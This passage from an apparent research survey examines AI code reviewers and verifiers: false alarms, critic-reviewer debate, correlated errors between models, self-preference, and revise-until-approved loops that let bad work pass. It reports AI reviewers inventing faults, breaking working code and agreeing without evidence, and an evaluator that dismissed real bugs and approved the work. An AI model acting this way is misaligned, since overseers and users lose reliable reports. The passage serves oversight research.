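| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 89.7 → 92.3 | 34.7 → 39.6 | 1.66 → 1.69 |

In three of the four rows, $d'$ hardly changes, although the models reject more of both kinds of program. The increase in the first row depends on three faulty programs that Claude no longer accepted. The full prompt made the two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, more critical but also somewhat worse at judging, with $d'$ falling by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on both collections.

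The full prompt isn't quite an instruction to look for faults, because the model still has to judge whether the code meets the requirement, and it has extra work only when the answer is no. Together with Shahriar and colleagues' comparison, though, the results suggest that prompts which invite criticism mostly lower the threshold for reporting a fault. All the models in both studies now have successors, which may already be better at telling sound work from faulty work.

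### What invented faults look like

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Invented faults therefore take longer to dismiss than remarks about style would, because a reader has to work through an alleged error in the logic.

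A reviewer can be right to reject a piece of work and still explain the fault wrongly. When models rightly rejected faulty programs, their explanations nearly always described the symptom, such as an incorrect result, but matched the known type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-4o did the matching, so these figures contain some error. An agent that receives a correct rejection with the wrong explanation may repair the wrong part.

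Some apparent false alarms are real findings. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few cases in which a model correctly rejected a faulty program that had passed the tests. Models also sometimes rejected correct code because they misinterpreted a statement or couldn't see code that it relied on.

OpenAI found the same trade-off when it developed CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rank several critiques of the result. They trained the critic to write critiques like those the contractors ranked highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

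In McAleese and colleagues' study, longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this tradeoff, their software generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's predicted quality score for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. The researchers didn't know what size of bonus would be best for the people using the critiques.

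Changing that bonus is much like moving a threshold, but CriticGPT's training seems to have made it better at telling real bugs from false ones. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's code. An instruction in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than this training.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not about code, that a first human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic therefore found serious problems that people had missed. Most of its complaints didn't lead to a substantially lower rating, which is unsurprising for answers that had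 already passed one inspection.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones. This suggests that a second check can remove false findings without losing many true ones, although the study used 2024 models and mostly short pieces of code.

### A critic that audits the review

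A second agent can try to do what those contractors did. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a setup in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played three roles. A coding agent writes the code, a reviewer looks for bugs, and a critic decides whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange text until they agree, for up to five rounds, while the code stays unchanged. The coding agent then revises the code, and the review starts again.

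On 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the coding agent alone solved 77%. Adding one reviewer left the figure at 77%, and adding two independent reviewers lowered it to 75%. MARS, an existing method where a fourth agent combines three separate reviews, reached 82%. The reviewer and critic reached 87%, but they could trigger several revisions while the single reviewer's findings led to only one, so part of the gain may come from the additional revisions.

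The arrangement did worse when Qiu and Gill evaluated the reviews themselves. They used the 100 pull requests in Kumar's SWE-PRBench benchmark, and a GPT-5.2 judge compared each review with human reviewers' comments.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompts | 0.533 |

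Two of the failures show what went wrong in the first version. In one, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently rejected the objection without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, because the agents agreed that the work was sound without enough evidence. They also use the term when agents agree on faults without enough evidence, as happened in the other failure. There, the reviewer listed one real bug and a few doubtful ones, and the critic endorsed them all and added another doubtful one. The judge considered three of the five resulting comments fabricated.

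The first version had already allowed the critic to disagree, and that wasn't enough. The revised prompts told the critic to say whether it had code that contradicted a finding or only a doubt about it. If it had only a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The reviewer also had to keep every finding the critic accepted and include any bug the critic added. The revised prompts mainly require evidence for each side of a disagreement, although the paper's abstract describes the change as adding explicit disagreement.

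F1 rose by 0.076 over the first version, but only by 0.030 over two reviewers that never communicated. Qiu and Gill give no significance tests. They examined failures from the same 100 pull requests they later used to measure the improvement, so the new prompts may suit those pull requests better than others. They also didn't test the parts of the prompt change separately. Because the judge used human comments as the standard, a real bug that no human had mentioned could count as a false alarm.

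On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, Claude Code solved 75.2% with the reviewer and critic and 71.6% without them. That is 18 more problems, but it took about 4.5 times as many tokens. This test used the first version of the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the evidence rule helps an agent write better code.

One case from that test shows how an imagined fault can damage working code. The task was to add one option to a function in Astropy, an astronomy library. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The coding agent added code to handle that case and removed an existing setting. The result failed the tests, while Claude Code's smaller change, made without a reviewer, passed.

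### Requiring a failing test

The most direct protection against invented faults is to require a test that fails because of the alleged fault. Agarwal, an independent researcher who used teams of agents to look for security flaws in widely used software, adopted this rule after the agents wrongly reported that OpenSSL, an encryption library, would reveal secret information through its different responses to malformed messages. All ten agents assigned to review the claim, including one that used a stronger model, endorsed it. Another agent, working in a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. Two different wrong keys produced identical results, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

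A test can also be wrong. In a later search, a program meant to demonstrate a leak in another library, wolfSSL, detected a value it had calculated itself. To catch this kind of error, a team can check that the test passes once someone repairs the alleged fault. For the complaint about strangers' invoices, the test should show that the current code gives Ana Ben's PDF and that the code refuses her after the agent adds an ownership check.

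Jin and Chen tried an automated version of this idea. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both the original and the fix through tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, the software reversed the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Wrong acceptances rose slightly in most cases.

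Those results are better than a team can expect in ordinary work, because the software used the benchmarks' own tests, which are close to an answer key. A team reviewing a new feature would have to write its own tests, and these may miss a fault that the reviewer correctly identified. Passing the existing tests is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's finding is wrong.

### Trying to refute each finding

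When a finding is hard to test, a second agent can still look for reasons it is wrong. In Agarwal's procedure, two agents try to refute a new finding while a third argues for it. The refuting agents see the claim but not the argument in its favour. A finding goes forward only if neither of the first two can refute it from the code and the third can describe a plausible attack. Findings that pass go through another round with more agents, then a test where possible, and finally a check by a model from another company.

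About 79% of roughly 171 candidate findings failed somewhere in this process. In the two searches that used the final version of the procedure throughout, 25 of 30 candidates failed. The rest led to several confirmed vulnerabilities, but nobody checked how many of the rejected findings were real. Agarwal also didn't remove the steps one at a time, so it's unclear how much the refuting agents contributed. One person ran the whole project and changed the procedure along the way.

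At least one rejection was a mistake. The agents unanimously dismissed a bug in the colour-management library lcms2 because the smallest file that could trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way to deliver it. Another agent, asked to look for other ways to trigger the bug, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that did. The bug later received an official vulnerability number. Failing to find an attack is much weaker evidence against a bug than a line of code that makes the attack impossible, so rejecting a finding needs as much evidence as reporting one.

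A refuting agent improves the result only if it removes false findings at a higher rate than true ones. Suppose it receives the eager reviewer's 15 true and 21 false flags. If it rejects half of each, precision stays at 42% and the team loses seven or eight real faults. If it rejects 10% of the true flags and 80% of the false ones, about 13 true and 4 false flags remain. Precision is then 76%, and $d'$ for the two agents together is about 2.05, up from 1.3. An eager first reviewer makes sense with that kind of refuting agent, which can remove false alarms but can't restore faults that the first reviewer never reported.

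### Permission to report nothing

A prompt that asks a reviewer to look for faults can also state that "no faults found" is a valid result. Adding this takes almost no effort, but none of these studies compares the same prompt with and without that statement.

Allowing a reviewer to say that the work is correct isn't enough by itself to prevent false complaints. Every prompt in Jin and Chen's experiment allowed the model to say that the program was correct, but even with the shortest prompt, the models rejected between a quarter and three-quarters of the correct programs. Qiu and Gill's reviewer prompt included an instruction to report when a change looked correct, but the first version still produced speculative complaints.

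The permission can also make the reviewer miss real faults. In another of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, the prompt began by saying that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms. The task was the same, but recall was 25.4 points lower than with the neutral prompt. Recall barely changed when the prompt instead warned that missing a vulnerability could cause serious damage. A team that wants fewer invented faults should therefore be careful about praising clean reviews in the prompt, and should test any new wording both on changes with known faults and on changes without faults.

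## How independent is a reviewer built on the same model?

A reviewer built on the same model starts with a fresh context, but its errors are not independent of the original agent's because both have the same misconceptions. Suppose most of the web code the model learned from checks only that a user has logged in. The agent may then write an invoice endpoint that doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to the user, and the reviewer may miss the omission.

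Experiments show that models accept wrong answers more readily when those answers come from themselves or from similar models. Using another company's model has limited benefit, because good models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them. If the other model is less capable, its weaker reviewing can also outweigh the benefit of its different training.

### What correlated misses cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Usually they aren't independent, because a fault that one reviewer misses is more likely than average to escape the other. Let $m$ be the share of faults each reviewer misses and $r$ the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The covariance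 of the misses is $r\,m(1-m)$, and adding it to the figure for independent reviewers gives the share of faults that both miss:

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

The second reviewer catches a share $(1-r)(1-m)$ of the faults that the first one missed. With $m$ at 30%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
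| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Two reviewers may tend to miss the same faults because they reason in similar ways, or because those faults are hard for any reviewer to spot. The harm is the same in both cases, but replacing one reviewer with a different model can help in the first case and does little in the second.

Spaceflight and defence projects commonly use independent verification and validation, in which an organisation other than the developer checks whether software meets its specification and serves its purpose. Under standards for the practice, the checkers should have separate staff, management and funding, and should form their own understanding of the problem. A fresh session of the same model is less independent, more like the original engineer reviewing the work after forgetting the project.

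Even people working separately can make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

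### Which model checks the answer

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how a verifier model's relationship to the solver model affects its checking. They used 37 open models and nine benchmarks, which included Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, school and competition maths, and questions on general and specialist knowledge. The solver answered a problem, and the verifier reasoned about the solution before judging it correct or incorrect. The verifier was either the same model as the solver (self-verification), a different model from the same series, such as another size of Llama 3 (same-family verification), or a model from a different series (cross-family verification).

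The verifier's prompt always presented the work as a student's answer and left out the session that had produced it. Even self-verification was therefore a fresh-context review, so the earlier conversation can't explain its results. Self-attribution bias is also an unlikely cause, because it depends mostly on the work appearing in the model's own turn.

To measure how much a verifier helps, Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the precision of the verifier's acceptances minus the solver's unaided accuracy. Precision here means the share of accepted answers that are right, not the share of reported faults that are real. If the solver is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, then

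$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,w} - a.$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, it lets 24 through, so 54 of the 78 accepted answers, or 69%, are right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, it lets 8 through, and 87% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. A verifier that accepted 90% of both right and wrong answers would leave accuracy at 60%.

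Lu and colleagues also use verifier gain to predict how much a solver improves when it keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Across 144 solver-verifier pairs, the prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. However, the formula pools all the problems. If the solver always gets a certain problem wrong, more attempts only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer, so the actual improvement can be smaller than the verifier gain.

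Verification produced the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger gains when it checked another model in its family, and the largest when it checked a model from a different family. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. As models improved, they became more useful for checking other families' work but not their own.

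The strongest families, Qwen3 and a group of DeepSeek reasoning models, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can use these phrases without really checking, but the pattern fits the explanation Stav and colleagues suggested for Gemini Pro's small gains from revising its answers.

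Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity itself matters by converting the solutions of 12 models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measuring how close each pair of models was on average. A verifier accepted more of another model's wrong answers the closer the two models were. Across families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by an average of 35.4 points, but afterwards they gained less from checking their own work and more from checking other families' work.

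Some of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification may come from the solver's strength rather than the similarity between solver and verifier. A strong solver leaves little room for improvement. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is less than 4 points higher than the solver's own accuracy when the solver starts at 95%, compared with 27 points higher when it starts at 60%. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, but the average across families includes many weaker solvers. The solver's strength also affects how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, because a strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard problems, where any verifier might struggle. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally able model from another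 family.

Some of the cross-family pairs also share an origin, because the DeepSeek models in the experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own larger model. The measured benefit of using a truly different model is therefore probably too low. All the models had at most 72 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved reviewing a code change or a long document. Every kind of verification helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall, which matches the earlier finding that self-correction works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

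### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
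|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

This measure suits review because a reviewer that would make the same mistake as the author is likely to confirm it, while one that would make a different mistake will at least disagree, which serves as a warning. It doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, so its percentages can't be used as $r$ in the formula for joint misses.

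After adjusting for other traits, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on the HELM leaderboard. A shared architecture, which they could identify only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, a much larger effect than that of coming from the same company.

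Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and some of those will tempt almost any model. Good models will also agree on correct answers that the answer key mistakenly marks wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. They started from an existing measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

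$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions by chance and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, $k$ equals the correlation $r$ in the formula for joint misses. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

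Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own series as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller model's 41%. After adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged, the researchers found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score, depending on the judge.

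A judge without an answer key compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it tends to accept errors it would have made itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor related models. When Kim and colleagues used models' own answers as a substitute answer key, the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the same company.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in groups of similar ability and found that better models made more similar errors, even across developers. If that trend has continued, switching to another company's model gives less independence than it once did. But all these results came from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers couldn't change how similar two models were without also changing their abilities, so they can't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

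A forecasting study found an even higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", so averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

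Using 0.77 as $r$ in the formula for joint misses would be wrong, because 0.77 is a correlation between forecast errors, while $r$ is the correlation between the reviewers' missed faults. Forecast errors are correlated partly because everyone's forecast is compared with the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is also loose, since the human range comes from earlier research rather than from these 568 questions.

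### Agents that fail on the same projects

Multiple-choice tests and forecasts are very different from the code that agents write. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests each. Every chain rebuilt part of an open-source project, and each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents came from several companies and included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Hidden tests checked whether the final code was correct.

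On average, an agent completed about half of the 280 chains. If the agents had failed independently, all ten would have failed on the first attempt at fewer than one chain. Instead, all ten failed on the first attempt at 16% of the chains, or about 45, and all ten completed another 16%. Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger agents completed more of the individual requests, not different ones.

These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, and some of the chains were harder than others. A request might also have left out something that the hidden tests required. To prevent this, Cuadron and Gupta had three families of models compare every request with its tests. But a model wrote the requests, so an ambiguity could still have misled all ten agents, much as one specification misled Knight and Leveson's programmers. An outside reviewer given the same ambiguous request could be misled too.

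### When self-preference is earned

A model can prefer text it generated even when it isn't told which text is its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported this self-preference in a 2024 study of summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Because a summary has no single correct version, it is hard to tell bias from good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always prefers its own work to a much weaker model's may be right.

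Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two by using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems, general-knowledge questions and short programs. They had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, without showing which model had written each answer. Each model judged every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

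Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right, and found that most of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The latter figure was 73% for general knowledge, and on programs the large models chose their own faulty version in roughly 50% to 75% of such cases.

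The two maths results are consistent because a strong model's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another in 100 pairs, each with exactly one right answer, and its own is right in 95. If it picks its own answer in all 95 of those pairs and in four of the other five, it is correct in 95 of the 99 cases where it prefers its own work. A team that measured only how often that preference was justified would think the judge excellent, even though it missed four of its own five errors, which are what the team needs a reviewer to catch.

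The judge may favour these answers because it repeats the reasoning that produced them, rather than because it wrote them. A model that solved a problem one way is likely to solve it the same way when judging, reach the same result and conclude that the other answer is mistaken. It might reject the correct answer just as often if a different model had written the wrong one. Chen and colleagues couldn't test this because every pair in their experiment included one of the judge's own answers. If this explanation is right, hiding who wrote the answer or starting a new session won't help.

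Chen and colleagues found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the preference for wrong answers. Asking a reviewer to work through the problem first is easier than finding a different model, but the finding comes from short tasks and models that have since been replaced.

### A different reviewer or a better one?

A different model improves the chance of catching what the first one missed only if it is good enough at the job. When two reviewers miss different shares of faults, $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share that both miss is

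$$m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

The table applies this to invented figures. A first reviewer misses 30% of faults, and a team has three candidates for a second one.

| Second reviewer | Faults it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Different model, equally able | 30% | 0.2 | 13.2% |
| Different model, weaker | 60% | 0.2 | 22.5% |

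The weaker model is the worst choice here, although its errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's than a second copy of the same model's would be. Even if its misses were independent, the two reviewers together would still miss 18%. Chen and colleagues' results suggest looking for a capable code reviewer among models that write code well. Across their models, the ability to write correct programs had a correlation of 0.90 with the ability to pick the correct one of two programs.

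*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* tested the trade-off with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each model drafted solutions to 116 medium and hard competitive-programming problems, then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It had to return a complete program, which could be the draft unchanged.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved, before and after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
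|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

A fresh run of GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of GPT-5.5's own failures, so using the same model is no reason to skip a review. Some of those fixes may have come from solving the problem again, since the reviewer was given the full problem and returned a whole program. Claude fixed five more, but it was also the better programmer, so the extra fixes could reflect its skill, its different training or both.

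Having a different model, GPT-5.5, review Claude's drafts made things worse. GPT-5.5 fixed no more failures than Claude did, and it broke 13 working programs where Claude broke three. In one of the 13, it replaced a correct method of tracking a median with one that failed the tests. Kim and colleagues' judges similarly underestimated models that were more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer will mark a correct one as wrong.

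Requiring the reviewer to return a program probably made the damage worse. A reviewer that only lists faults can't break the code directly, although the agent that wrote the code might act on its false alarms. The paper suggests asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing. Its results come from one pair of models and from problems that fit in a single file.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured how well reviewers found errors, without having them rewrite anything. It reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the Cross-Context Review experiment and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for a fresh session of Claude and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude could easily be due to chance.

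In Song's study, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews, a significant difference. Much of that improvement could have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from mixing models, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that wasn't significant.

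Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54, but they shared 65, a correlation of about 0.31. Song's counts imply a correlation of at least 0.35 for two fresh Claude reviews, and 0.54 for one pair of runs. Using a different model seems to have made the misses somewhat less correlated, though still far from independent. The matching program was crude, so these values are rough.

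The best sign that a different model can help for reasons other than skill comes from the ten technical tutorials. On these, all six arrangements with another company's model scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). The six included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did poorly overall, so it probably wasn't just a better reviewer. But on code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1. Song didn't test either pattern for significance, and the matching program may have undercounted the findings in Claude's English-language reviews.

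Other companies' models also raised false alarms. By Song's keyword count, 9.4% of these came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those cases the reviewer wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. This could happen when an older reviewer checks work that uses newer software. Letting the reviewer look up the documentation should prevent many of these mistakes.

A team can compare candidate reviewers on the same mix of faulty and sound changes that it uses to test prompts. It should first check how accurately each one judges the changes, and then whether the best candidates miss the same faults. Cuadron and Gupta's agents were right only 53% of the time when they judged finished code without knowing who had written it. A second reviewer at that level would add little, however different its training was.

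Independence can also come from a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, passing tests that an agent had written for its own code barely lowered the chance that the code was wrong, possibly because the tests and the code reflected the same misunderstandings. The experiment also had hidden tests from the projects' human developers. When agents that failed a hidden test were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair their work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

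## What happens when the agent revises until the reviewer approves?

In a revise-and-review loop, a reviewer reports faults in the agent's work, the agent revises it, and the reviewer checks it again, until the reviewer approves or the budget runs out. Models have used such loops to solve contest math problems that they rarely solved in one attempt. But each rejection also gives the agent another chance to get bad work past the reviewer, so what an approval means depends on the rule for stopping.

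### What an approval is worth

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of bad work, and its mistakes are independent from one review to the next. An agent that can't solve the problem submits up to five bad versions, stopping when one is approved. The chance that the reviewer approves one of them is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. If a single version must instead pass five reviews, the chance that a bad one is accepted is $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. But this stricter rule also rejects more good work, since a good version with a 90% chance of passing each review passes all five only 59% of the time.

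Other rules fall in between. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, counts a proof as correct if at least three of four reviews by a cheap model pass it. Those reviewers also get a reference proof, which nobody has for new work. The table applies three rules to the example reviewer, for one submitted version.

| Rule | Bad version passes | Good version passes | Approved work that is good, if half of submissions are | Approved work that is good, if 1 in 100 submissions is |
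|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | 90% | 75% | 3% |
| Three of four | 8% | 95% | 92% | 10% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 59% | 99.6% | 71% |

The last two columns differ so much because most submissions on a very hard task are bad, so even if the reviewer wrongly accepts only a small share of them, they outnumber the good ones. A single approval is fairly good evidence that the work is correct when the agent usually succeeds, but it is almost no evidence on a problem at the limit of the agent's ability, where people are most likely to let a loop run for a long time.

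These figures assume that the reviewer's misses are random. If 10% of bad versions contain a fault this reviewer never notices, and it approves the other bad versions 22% of the time, one review still lets through 30% of bad work. Five reviews let through 10%, and fifty would do no better. Adding reviewers has a similar limit if they share a misconception.

### An evaluator that operates the application

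In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a loop for building software with three Claude agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests and grades each feature. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives the evaluator's criticism.

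Besides reading the code, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also checks the server and database. Before the generator writes any code, the two agents agree on what will count as finished. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. One was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with tiles, but the evaluator found that tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended.

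The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning to work this well. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt to correct them. He found tuning the evaluator much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Separate context alone did not make the evaluator strict enough, and it also needed better instructions.

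With Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent worked on the game maker for 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into features and had the evaluator test the application only after a complete build. Building a music production program this way took just under four hours and cost $124.70. The evaluator's three reviews cost $10.39 in total, much less than the $42.77 spent on the two rounds of building that followed its criticism. In the first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button didn't capture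 any sound. He concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and that the newer model can reliably do harder tasks without one.

The account shows that the loop can catch serious faults, but not how much the evaluator contributed. The two versions of the game maker also differed in planning and division of work, and one cost twenty times as much as the other. Each version was run only once, and the person who built the system judged the results. A single agent with a full specification and $200 to spend might have closed much of the gap.

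### Five clean reviews for an Olympiad proof

Contest mathematics offers better evidence, because experts can grade the finished proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran a loop of review and revision on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A model wrote a proof, then reviewed and improved it. The same model, given a verifier prompt, the problem and the proof, checked each step and reported faults without trying to fix them. The prompt distinguished critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't establish it.

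An optional step removed mistaken complaints from the verifier's report. The model then revised the proof, and the verifier checked it again. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it passed five times, and abandoned it if serious faults persisted through the rounds. Huang and Yang could then start over with a new attempt.

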